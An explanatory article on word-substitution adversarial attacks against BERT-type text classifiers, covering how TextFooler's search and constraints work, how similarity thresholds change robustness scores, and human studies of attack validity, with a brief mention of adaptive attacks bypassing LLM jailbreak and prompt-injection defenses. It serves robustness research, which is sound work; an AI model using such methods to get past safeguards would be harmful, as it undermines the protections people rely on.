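# Attack constraints and adaptive evaluation in measuring the robustness of text models

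## How word-substitution attacks and robustness scores work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers use such inputs to measure robustness, which is how often a model still gives the right answer when an attacker alters its input. For models that classify text, such as film reviews by sentiment or news stories by topic, one of the most widely studied methods is the word-substitution attack, a search that replaces words in an input, usually with supposed synonyms, until the model's prediction changes. It is a type of discrete attack, which changes actual characters, words or tokens (the units in which a model reads text).

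A text model's robustness score depends on the model and on which words the attacker may use, how close the altered text must stay to the original, how many times the attacker may run the model, and whether the attacker has taken the defense into account. Two evaluators can therefore test the same classifier, make no errors, and publish very different scores. This problem is most serious for a popular group of defenses that train a model on slightly shifted versions of the numerical vectors that represent words. Attackers can usually enter only words, not vectors, so it takes separate evidence to show that this training stops them.

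### Why text has no invisible change

The idea of an adversarial example came to text from image recognition, where a change can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an image classifier's answer by shifting pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. Digital images often discard differences smaller than 1/255 of their range, so a classifier should not treat two pictures differently when they differ by less than that. Evaluators of image models can therefore cap the change to every pixel at a tiny number, and hardly anyone will dispute that the picture still shows the same thing.

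Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different strings of text are never entirely indistinguishable, so someone has to decide which visible changes to allow. The paper sorts the possible rules into four kinds and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks a rule about meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks one about grammar. "5umm3r's" breaks a rule about how far the spelling may stray from the original. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and grammar but breaks the fourth kind of rule, because it makes a reader suspect that somebody has tampered with the line.

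Which of these rules should apply depends on what the attacker wants. A student disguising a plagiarized paper needs correct grammar, but people who share a pirated PDF may not mind alterations they know about, as long as they can follow the text. A substitution can also change the correct label without changing the meaning. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" would have this effect. A valid adversarial example is therefore an altered text that fools the model while people still give it the original meaning or label, and it is worth checking whether a study asked its judges about the meaning or the label.

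### The four parts of an attack

Much of the later literature describes attacks using the vocabulary of *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library containing 16 published attacks rebuilt from shared components. Each attack consists of a goal, a way of generating altered texts, a set of constraints and a search method. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, uses the same scheme and treats every attack as a constrained search.

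An attack's goal defines what counts as success. This is usually any wrong label, but an attacker may want a particular wrong label or, against a translation system, a translation that shares no words with the original translation. A word-substitution attack chooses replacements from a substitution set, which contains the candidates it may try for a given word. These candidates may come from a thesaurus, a table of word vectors, or a language model's predictions for a blanked-out word. An attack constraint is a rule that the altered text must satisfy. For example, a constraint may require the new word to be the same part of speech, require that a grammar checker find no new errors, or limit the share of words the attack can change. The search method determines which candidates the attack tries and in what order.

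*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that illustrates how the parts work together. In this example, the target is a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model that researchers adapt to particular tasks. The attacker can submit texts and see the predicted label and the model's confidence in it, but not the model's internals. The input, taken from the TextAttack paper, is the review "Perfect performance by the actor", which the classifier rates positive with 99% confidence. The paper's example gives only the original and final texts, but the algorithm determines the steps between them.

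TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and queries the model on what remains. For a word w in a text X with correct label Y, the importance score is the drop in confidence,

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w),

and if the deletion itself flips the label, the rise in confidence in the new label is added on top. Without "perfect" the review reads "performance by the actor", which contains no praise at all, so "perfect" very likely comes first. The attack sets aside function words such as "by" and "the", since replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.

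Next the attack collects the nearest supposed synonyms of "perfect" and discards those with a different part of speech. It tries each remaining word in the sentence, discards any that changes the whole sentence too much, and queries the model on the rest. If some of these texts change the prediction, the attack keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowered the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking, perhaps "performance". Here one swap is enough, and the model classifies "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence. The phrase is a little odd, but a human reader would still take it as praise.

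The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best immediate option at each word and never revisits that choice. This takes little compute, but the search can miss attacks that would succeed. If two replacements would flip the label together but neither lowers the confidence when tried alone, a greedy attack drops both.

### Embeddings and similarity scores

The filters for "similar word" and "similar sentence" both rest on embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a program learns from large amounts of text in such a way that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

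cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. A similarity threshold is the lowest score at which an attack accepts an alteration.

Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms because words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) lists "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive" as the five nearest neighbors of "expensive" in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. An attack that used this list could change "an expensive restaurant" to "an inexpensive restaurant" and count the model's changed answer as a mistake.

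Counter-fitting adjusts finished word vectors using 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs from existing dictionaries. It minimizes the sum of three penalties, which apply when antonyms' vectors are less than a right angle apart, when synonyms' vectors are any distance apart, and when words that were close neighbors drift apart. The third penalty keeps the rest of the vocabulary roughly where it was. After counter-fitting, the neighbors of "expensive" no longer include its opposites and are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". But "afford" is not a synonym, though a part-of-speech check would catch it, and "overpriced", which would pass that check, implies a criticism that "expensive" need not imply. On SimLex-999, a collection of word pairs that people had ranked for similarity, counter-fitting raised the rank correlation with human judgment from 0.41 to 0.58 for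 GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a stronger set of vectors. Individual annotators reach 0.78 on average. TextFooler takes its candidate substitutes from counter-fitted vectors.

For whole sentences the common tool is the Universal Sentence Encoder, which Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) described in *Universal Sentence Encoder*. It turns a sentence into a vector of 512 numbers, and an attack compares the vectors of the original and the altered text. Cer and colleagues compute similarity from the angle between them,

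sim(u, v) = 1 − arccos(cos(u, v)) / π,

while attacks often use the plain cosine, and the two scales do not agree. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees, which is 0.67 on the angular scale, so a threshold tells a reader little unless the formula comes with it.

The more accurate of the encoder's two versions reached a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on the test part of a standard set of sentence pairs. This is respectable agreement on average, but nobody had chosen those pairs to exploit the encoder. An attack searches for texts that clear the similarity threshold and also change the model's answer. Some texts will do both because the swap changed the meaning and the encoder failed to detect the change. Only human readers can determine how often that happens.

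### How a threshold shrinks the search

A small change in a similarity threshold can greatly change how many texts an attack can try. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, calculate that a text with W words and T possible replacements for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, since every position can also keep its original word. A review with ten replaceable words and five allowed candidates for each therefore has 6^10, or 60,466,176, versions, counting the original. If a higher similarity threshold leaves only one candidate per word, there are 2^10, or 1,024, versions, so the search space is 59,049 times smaller even though the model is the same.

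The smaller search space gives a more accurate robustness score if the stricter test removes bad synonyms, which cause false alarms, but removing good synonyms hides real weaknesses.

A greedy attack like TextFooler also tests very little of the larger space. It uses ten queries to rank the words and at most fifty to try replacements, so it makes at most sixty queries in a space of sixty million texts. If it fails, that shows only that this search, with these candidates, found no adversarial example.

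### From a search to a score

Evaluators report the outcome of many such searches in two ways. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack has tried to alter them. Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs for which the attack achieves its goal. There is no point in attacking a text that the model already gets wrong, so the attempts normally cover only the inputs it gets right, and clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered text, links the two scores:

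accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports a BERT news classifier with 94.5% clean accuracy, against which TextFooler succeeds 79.6% of the time. The formula gives an accuracy under attack of 0.945 × 0.204, or 19.3%. The reported figure is 19.1%. The two differ slightly because Li, Xu and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the full test set and the attack scores on 1,000 sampled texts.

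Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can rank models differently. A model with 95% clean accuracy and a 60% attack success rate has 38.0% accuracy under attack. A second model with 88% clean accuracy and a 57% attack success rate has 37.8% accuracy under attack, so it ranks better on the first score and slightly worse on the second. Both scores count every altered text that passes the automatic constraints, even if a person would reject it.

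Yoo and colleagues measured how much the choice of search method matters compared with the choice of search space. They attacked BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with unlimited queries, in several search spaces. One drew candidates from counter-fitted word vectors and set a minimum word similarity. Another used HowNet, a hand-built dictionary of meanings, and had no such minimum. Both also checked sentence similarity and part of speech. Among the search methods, beam search keeps the eight best altered texts at each step, while greedy search keeps only one. Particle swarm optimization maintains sixty altered texts and recombines them for up to twenty rounds.

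| Search method | Counter-fitted vectors: success rate | Average queries | HowNet: success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

In the counter-fitted space, switching from the search that uses the fewest queries to the one that uses the most raises the attack success rate by 13.5 percentage points but takes about a hundred times as many queries. Keeping the first search and replacing the counter-fitted space with HowNet raises it by 58 points. Anyone comparing attack success rates should therefore first check the substitution sets and constraints. Yoo and colleagues complain that earlier papers often changed these along with the search method and credited the method for the improvement. Results also depend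 on the query budget, the maximum number of times an attack may run the model on one input. On the Yelp reviews, the ranked greedy searches led when the budget was small, but the slower greedy and beam searches overtook them as it grew.

### Training on shifted embeddings

The obvious way to harden a model is to train it on attacked inputs, but running a fresh word search for every training text is slow. Embedding-space adversarial training avoids the search. It shifts the vectors that represent the words, in whatever direction raises the model's loss (its error on the correct answer), and trains on the result. Li and colleagues write the objective as

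min over θ of E_(x, y) [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ].

Here X is the set of embedding vectors for the text x, y is the correct label, f_θ is the model with parameters θ, L is the loss and δ is the shift. The inner maximization finds the shift of length at most ε that raises the loss most. The outer minimization finds the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training data under these worst-case shifts.

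Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so training follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016), which brought the technique to text, takes a single step of length ε. It also rescales the embeddings to a fixed size, because otherwise the model could learn very long vectors that make the shift negligible. Later methods such as FreeLB take several smaller steps.

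Miyato and colleagues designed their training method to improve accuracy on ordinary text. On IMDB film reviews, a variant that also uses unlabeled text cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. They write that the training is "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a shifted embedding does not map to any word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

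A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the gap between the points used in training and real word swaps. "Perfect" is at (1.0, 0.2) and "spotless" is at (0.7, 0.6), a distance of 0.5. With ε = 0.1, training covers every point within 0.1 of "perfect". Most likely no other word in the vocabulary lies there, so the model is trained on points that no typed text can produce. An attacker would swap in "spotless", which is five times as far from "perfect" as the farthest point covered in training. Four such swaps in one text produce a combined shift of 1.0, since the lengths add as the square root of a sum of squares. Raising ε enough to include "spotless" may also include words with quite different meanings, and training would then push the model to keep the old label for those as well.

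The training may still help, because a model whose answers are stable close to each word may also be more stable farther away. But low loss under small shifts is not evidence of this, so robustness to discrete attacks has to be tested separately.

### Three ways to test a defense

The test that takes the least effort is a replay, in which an evaluator collects altered texts that an undefended model got wrong and feeds them to the defended one. Those texts exploit the undefended model's mistakes, so the defended model can get them right while making new mistakes on other texts.

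Running a standard attack afresh is a more demanding test, because the search queries the defended model and looks for its weak points. The measured robustness then depends on the attack. In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sentiment data and attacked it with DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and with TextFooler. The network's accuracy was 23.5% under DeepWordBug and 2.2% under TextFooler. After 20 rounds of training on DeepWordBug's examples, those figures rose to 35.1% and 4.8%. An evaluation with only DeepWordBug would have reported a decent gain and missed that the network still misclassified almost every input under TextFooler.

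An attack run directly against a model can cause fewer errors than examples reused from an attack on another model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network on adversarial images and found an error rate of 17.9% on adversarial images made against that network, but 19.6% on those made against an older one. The direct attack therefore missed a damaging alteration for at least 1.7% of the test images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and counting the most harmful one for each input.

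The same paper defines the hardest of the three tests, the adaptive attack. An attacker designs it after the defender has fully specified the defense, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the threat model, the agreed statement of what an attacker may know and do. If the defender then changes the defense, the attacker must take the new version into account. For text, this often means repairing a search that the defense has blocked. A greedy attack chooses word substitutions by looking for small drops in the classifier's confidence. If the classifier reports almost total certainty about every input, the attack can't tell which substitutions help, even if "spotless" would still flip the label. Such a model shows apparent robustness, because its accuracy under attack rises when the search is blocked but falls again once an attacker finds another signal to guide the search.

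In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defenses whose developers had already attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated because each defense needs an attack tuned to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also get past defenses that protect large language models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and against instructions hidden in material the model processes.

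## Tightening the similarity thresholds of TextFooler

An attack's successes count against a model only if people still understand the altered texts as they did the originals. Two research groups asked people to judge the output of TextFooler, the greedy attack described above, and reached opposite conclusions. The second group then tightened the attack's similarity thresholds until judges mostly approved of the altered texts, and the attack then failed on most inputs.

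### Settings and original results

For each word, Jin and colleagues let TextFooler consider up to 50 counter-fitted neighbors with a cosine similarity to the word above 0.7. The part-of-speech check and a minimum sentence similarity then narrowed the list.

Much of TextFooler's success comes from ranking the words by importance. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in random order, BERT's accuracy under attack on MR, a set of film reviews that average 20 words, was 68.3% instead of 11.5%.

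Using the ranking, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB film reviews and from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews. On SNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. On average, the attack changed 6.1% of the words in an IMDB review and 16.7% of those in an MR review.

Jin and colleagues also had people check 100 altered texts from MR, written to fool a recurrent network, and 100 from SNLI, written to fool BERT. Two native speakers did each task. Their labels for the original and altered texts agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. They also rated each altered text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. By these figures, most of TextFooler's successes would be valid adversarial examples, whether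 they are required to keep the original's label or its meaning.

### Asking whether the meaning survives

Morris and colleagues found many altered texts that seemed to break the attack's own rules. In one MR review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then classified the review as negative, which is arguably correct for the new wording.

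They suspected that earlier studies were wrong to ask whether two texts were "similar", because people may say yes when most of the words match, even if the few that differ reverse the meaning. Their survey showed each pair side by side with the differences highlighted and asked whether people agreed with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers required a mean of at least 4 (agree). For each attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful examples and collected ten answers per example from crowd workers.

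TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". Examples from GeneticAttack, an earlier word-substitution attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018, averaged 2.70.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the MR average of 3.37 becomes 0.59, compared with the 0.91 that Jin and colleagues reported. The wording probably explains part of this gap, but the judges and texts also differed. Jin and colleagues used university-educated judges who had passed a test, while Morris and colleagues hired crowd workers without testing them, and the MR texts came from attacks on different models. The crowd workers also disagreed among themselves, with only about five of the ten choosing the most common answer on average.

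Morris and colleagues also tested two of their other three kinds of constraint, leaving out spelling distance because a program can measure it directly. To test grammar, they ran LanguageTool, a rule-based checker, on each pair of texts. It found more errors in the altered version for 50% of TextFooler's examples. To test suspicion, they showed judges a shuffled mix of real and altered MR reviews and asked which ones a computer had changed. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged 57.0% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the real ones.

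### From ratings to thresholds

To find thresholds that match human judgments, Morris and colleagues then showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity in steps of 0.02, compared the average answers for each group, and chose 0.9 as the minimum similarity for words.

With the word threshold set at 0.9, they generated altered texts at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and repeated the meaning survey on 100 texts from each. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the altered texts kept the original meaning. Because these texts had already passed the word threshold, the ratings don't support using the 0.98 sentence threshold alone.

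TFAdjusted is TextFooler with these two thresholds and a LanguageTool check that rejects any substitution that introduces a new grammatical error. It keeps TextFooler's greedy search and applies the limits at every step. TextAttack's documentation page *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends deriving thresholds from human evaluation in this way. Hauser and colleagues, whose word-by-word study comes next, dispute the values of 0.9 and 0.98.

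### What the thresholds mean as angles

TFAdjusted's sentence threshold of 0.98 can't be compared directly with the 0.841 that TextAttack's code uses for TextFooler, because the two are on different scales. The 0.98 is a cosine, while the 0.841 is an angular similarity, which TextAttack computes with the same arccosine formula as Cer and colleagues. Under that formula, TextFooler's threshold corresponds to an angle of π × (1 − 0.840845) = 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.878.

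The threshold is an unusual number because of a bug in TextFooler's original code. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, TextFooler did not divide the angle by π, so its threshold of 0.5 allowed angles of up to half a radian. In the correct formula, 0.5 would allow angles of up to 90 degrees, where the cosine is zero. According to the same file, TextFooler's released code uses a word-similarity threshold of 0.5, not the 0.7 stated in the paper.

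| Threshold | Published value and scale | Largest angle | As a cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, words (paper) | 0.7, cosine | 45.6° | 0.700 |
| TextFooler, words (released code) | 0.5, cosine | 60.0° | 0.500 |
| TFAdjusted, words | 0.9, cosine | 25.8° | 0.900 |
| TextFooler, sentences | 0.841, angular | 28.6° | 0.878 |
| TFAdjusted, sentences | 0.98, cosine | 11.5° | 0.980 |

Even with every value on one scale, the two sentence thresholds may not be comparable, because they may use different encoders. The paper's appendix describes the 0.98 as a cosine between embeddings from a BERT model trained to judge sentence similarity, while the README file in Morris and colleagues' code repository describes it as a threshold for the Universal Sentence Encoder. Two encoders can produce quite different angles for the same pair of sentences, so it is unclear how much of the change from 28.6 to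 11.5 degrees reflects a stricter constraint.

TextAttack's default settings make another mistake easy. Its general sentence-encoder class defaults to cosine similarity, but its class for the Universal Sentence Encoder defaults to angular similarity. Someone who follows the README and enters 0.98 without specifying a scale gets a limit of 3.6 degrees, or a cosine of 0.998, and a much weaker attack than intended.

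Which texts the encoder compares also matters. TextAttack's version of TextFooler checks a window of 15 words around the latest change against the previous version of the text, not the original. Jin and colleagues' pseudocode also compares each candidate with the already altered text. Small changes can therefore add up. In the worst case, three swaps in the same window, each just within the half-radian limit, could move the text 1.5 radians (86 degrees) from the original, which is a cosine similarity of 0.07.

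The library's version skips the check for texts shorter than the window. That would exempt the MR review "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable", where TextFooler changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive by replacing "hardly" with "just".

### Attack success under the stricter limits

Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler with TFAdjusted on BERT classifiers for five datasets: three sets of reviews, SNLI, and MNLI, which has the same task as SNLI but more varied text. The ratings of how well the attacks preserved meaning cover only the reviews.

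| Dataset | Meaning rating, before → after | Texts with new grammar errors, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 52.8% → 0% | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 61.2% → 0% | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 28.3% → 0% | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | 26.7% → 0% | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | 20.1% → 0% | 95.1% → 14.8% |

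Attack success fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. On Yelp, where Jin and colleagues measured 97.0% clean accuracy, a 5.3% attack success rate corresponds to about 92% accuracy under attack, compared with the 6.6% they reported. The stricter definition of an acceptable substitution made BERT look robust without any added defense.

The examples that passed the tighter thresholds were better. Judges identified altered MR reviews with 58.8% accuracy, down from 69.2%, and the meaning ratings rose to about the required level of 4, with Yelp just short at 3.94. The zeros for grammar errors are less informative because LanguageTool was both the filter and the measure. No one rated the SNLI and MNLI examples, so the low success rates there depend on the thresholds suiting those texts too.

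The "before" figures for IMDB, Yelp and MR exactly match the attack success rates calculated from the accuracies in Jin and colleagues' paper, which suggests that Morris and colleagues took them from the original attack runs. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's search and constraints in their own library, on 1,000 MR reviews, the attack success rate was 91.1% instead of 86.6%. The like-for-like drop on MR is therefore from 91.1% to 10.6%, slightly larger than the table shows.

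The stricter attack also produces far fewer adversarial examples for training. From the 9,595 MR training reviews, TextFooler made 7,382 and TFAdjusted made 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to the training data and trained five models per set with different random seeds. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust to either attack. Jin and colleagues had reported that training on TextFooler's examples raised accuracy under attack on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between random seeds, and they suggest that the earlier gain may have come from training a single model that happened to do well. If a defense raises accuracy under attack by a few points in a single training run, that gain may also be due to the random seed.

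### Which limit stops the attack

To separate the three limits, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time from TFAdjusted and attacked BERT again.

| Limit removed | Yelp | IMDB | MR | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| Word threshold | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |
| Sentence threshold | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
| Grammar check | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |

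(The paper gives MNLI's rate with all limits as 14.3% here and 14.8% in its main results, without explaining the difference.)

The word threshold matters most on every dataset. On Yelp, removing it raises attack success from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the sentence threshold raises it only to 22.9%. On IMDB, the attack without a word threshold succeeds 87.1% of the time, more often than the original TextFooler, even though the sentence threshold of 0.98 still applies. One possible reason is that IMDB reviews average 215 words, so a single bad synonym may barely change the text's embedding. This explanation does not fit SNLI and MNLI neatly, since their texts are short and the attack also does well on them without the word threshold.

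The grammar check has a small effect when the word threshold is 0.9 because few candidates that could introduce an error remain. The checker also misses some errors. It would still be useful in the original TextFooler, where more than half of the altered IMDB reviews contained new errors.

Morris and colleagues report only success rates for these variants, not meaning ratings, so it is unclear how many of the extra successes come from bad synonyms and how many from good ones that the stricter limit had excluded. For example, a word threshold of 0.8 might readmit a fair number of valid examples along with the bad ones.

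### Search methods under equal constraints

Jin and colleagues had also claimed that TextFooler was a stronger attack than GeneticAttack. They reported success rates of 99.7% for TextFooler and 97.0% for GeneticAttack against recurrent networks trained on IMDB, and 95.8% and 70.0% against InferSent on SNLI. The two attacks have different constraints, however. According to the catalog of attacks in Morris and colleagues' TextAttack paper, both take their candidates from counter-fitted vectors, but GeneticAttack limits the share of changed words and screens substitutions with a language model, while TextFooler checks parts of speech and sentence similarity. GeneticAttack also requires a higher minimum word similarity, a cosine of 0.75 compared with 0.5 in TextFooler's code.

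The searches differ too. GeneticAttack keeps a population of altered texts, changes a randomly chosen word in each, and combines the more successful texts over many rounds. To find out which difference mattered, Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same constraints on 1,000 MR reviews.

| Constraints | Greedy search: success | Average queries | Genetic search: success | Average queries |
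|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 77 | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 27 | 12.0% | 4,432 |

Under equal constraints, the genetic search finds more adversarial examples than the greedy one, which reverses the reported ranking. TextFooler's reported advantage came from looser constraints. Changing the search method changes the result by only 1.4 or 3.9 percentage points, while changing the constraints changes it by more than 80. The genetic search also uses about 42 times as many queries as the greedy search under TextFooler's constraints and 164 times as many under TFAdjusted's. A test with a fixed limit on queries, as in later benchmarks of defenses, could therefore easily favor the greedy search.

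The genetic search beat TextFooler's deletion ranking in five of six comparisons by Yoo and colleagues, who tested BERT models for Yelp and MR in three search spaces each. The exception was Yelp with candidates from HowNet, where the genetic search reached 89.3% and the deletion ranking 91.9%. A plain greedy search, which reconsiders every word at each step instead of ranking them once, beat the genetic search in all three Yelp comparisons and used fewer queries. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because their constraints differ.

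### What a failed search shows

Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT-type models are "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks" once an attack must preserve meaning and grammar. Their evidence supports this for the attacks they ran, but it does not show that the texts on which those attacks failed have no valid adversarial examples.

On MR, the search method is probably not the main limitation. The genetic method made over a hundred times as many queries as the greedy one and found adversarial examples for only 1.4% more of the reviews. TFAdjusted's average of 27 queries also suggests this. Ranking the words of a 20-word review takes up to 20 queries, so the filters must have left the attack very few substitutions to try. For texts this short, an evaluator could test every permitted combination. If six words had two permitted replacements each, there would be 3^6 − 1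 = 728 altered versions, and testing them all would prove whether an adversarial example exists within those limits.

Longer texts allow far more combinations of word substitutions. Beam search and particle swarm both beat the ranked greedy search in Yoo and colleagues' Yelp tests, so a greedy attack's failure on a 150-word review is weaker evidence of robustness than its failure on a shorter text. Morris and colleagues compared the two searches under TFAdjusted's limits only on MR, so the 5.3% attack success rate on Yelp could rise with a better search.

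TFAdjusted cannot find adversarial examples that its constraints exclude. It replaces single words with very close neighbors, so it never rephrases a clause, and it rejects some substitutions that a reader might well accept. For example, TextFooler changed BERT's prediction on one MR review from negative to positive by replacing "a passable date film" with "a presentable date film". The meaning is arguably close enough, but TFAdjusted found no successful attack on that review. Morris and colleagues leave open how well BERT would handle paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning and grammar.

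Under the strict limits, TFAdjusted still succeeded on about one in ten of the MR reviews it attacked. In one successful attack, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" was enough to flip BERT's prediction, which is a real weakness even if the overall score looks reassuring.

How far the strict scores understate the problem depends on how many of TextFooler's original successes were valid, which can't be determined from an average rating. A mean of 3.28 could come from texts that all rate near 3, almost none of which would meet the standard of 4, or from a set in which half the texts rate 5 and the rest 1.56. If the second case held on Yelp, where TextFooler succeeded on 93.2% of inputs, about 47% of inputs would have a valid adversarial example, roughly nine times the 5.3% that TFAdjusted found.

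*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) studies altered texts that fool the similarity model instead of the classifier. It cites the re-evaluation as showing that people judged meaning to be preserved "around 65% of the time". But Morris and colleagues published average ratings, and 3.28 out of 5 is 66%, so the figure may be an average rating converted to a percentage. Estimating the share of valid examples requires judging whether each altered text, or each substitution in it, is valid.

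## Word-by-word human judgment of four attacks on BERT

In *Bert is Robust! A Case Against Word Substitution-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to rate single substitutions rather than whole texts. An average rating for a whole text can hide one bad substitution among several harmless ones. From the workers' ratings, they estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks they analyzed fail to preserve meaning. Their criterion is strict, since one bad substitution makes the whole text invalid.

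### The attacks and the ratings

The attacks targeted two BERT classifiers. One sorts AG News items, which average 44 words, into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The other labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Hauser and colleagues kept only Yelp reviews of at most 80 words, which average 46 words. Accuracy on unaltered text was 94.57% for AG News and 97.31% for Yelp.

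The study compared TextFooler with three attacks that take their candidate words from other sources. PWWS uses WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. BERT-Attack and BAE use words that BERT itself predicts for a position. These words may fit the sentence without meaning the same as the original word. BERT-Attack has the weakest constraints of the four, with no minimum word similarity and only a loose check on the sentence.

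For the ratings without context, ten workers saw each pair of words and rated how strongly they agreed that replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In a trial run, many workers agreed that this was true of "good" and "bad", apparently because both words fit into "Today was a ... day". Hauser and colleagues then added a warning about this mistake, mixed in control pairs such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected workers who gave strange answers to the control pairs.

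For the ratings in context, five workers compared the original and altered text fragments, and the researchers averaged their scores. The average score was above 5 for 24% of substitutions by TextFooler, 13% by PWWS, 7% by BERT-Attack and 3% by BAE.

### From single words to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every substitution in it is valid. If each substitution has the same chance p of being valid, independently of the others, a text with i changed words is valid with probability p^i. Across all successful attacks,

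p(valid) = Σ_i p(i) · p^i,

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change exactly i words. The chance of a valid text falls quickly as the number of changes grows:

| Attack | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| PWWS | 13% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| BAE | 3% | 0.09% | 0.003% |

Most attacks change far more than three words. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their AG News training texts, it replaced 24% of the words, or about ten words in an average-length text. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, counted 26,600 swapped words in 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on AG News, an average of 6.4 per text. The formula gives such texts almost no chance of being valid, so texts with one or two changed words make up nearly all of the share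 it estimates to be valid.

This allows a rough check of the estimate for TextFooler. In the same run on training texts, 11% of its AG News examples and 26% of its Yelp examples differed from the original by one or two words. On AG News, if all of the 11% had a single change, the valid share would be at most 0.11 × 24% + 0.89 × 1.4%, or 3.9%. On Yelp, if half of the 26% had one change and half had two, the valid share would be between 3.9% and 4.9%. Both results are consistent with the published figure of 96% invalid.

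### How firm the estimate is

The independence assumption probably makes the estimate too pessimistic. Valid substitutions are likely to cluster, because some texts have many words with good synonyms and others have hardly any. Suppose that in half of TextFooler's texts each substitution has a 48% chance of being valid, and in the other half none is valid. The overall share of valid substitutions is still 24%, but 11.5% of texts with two changes are valid, twice the 5.8% in the table. If each text had only valid or only invalid substitutions, 24% of texts would be valid however many words were changed.

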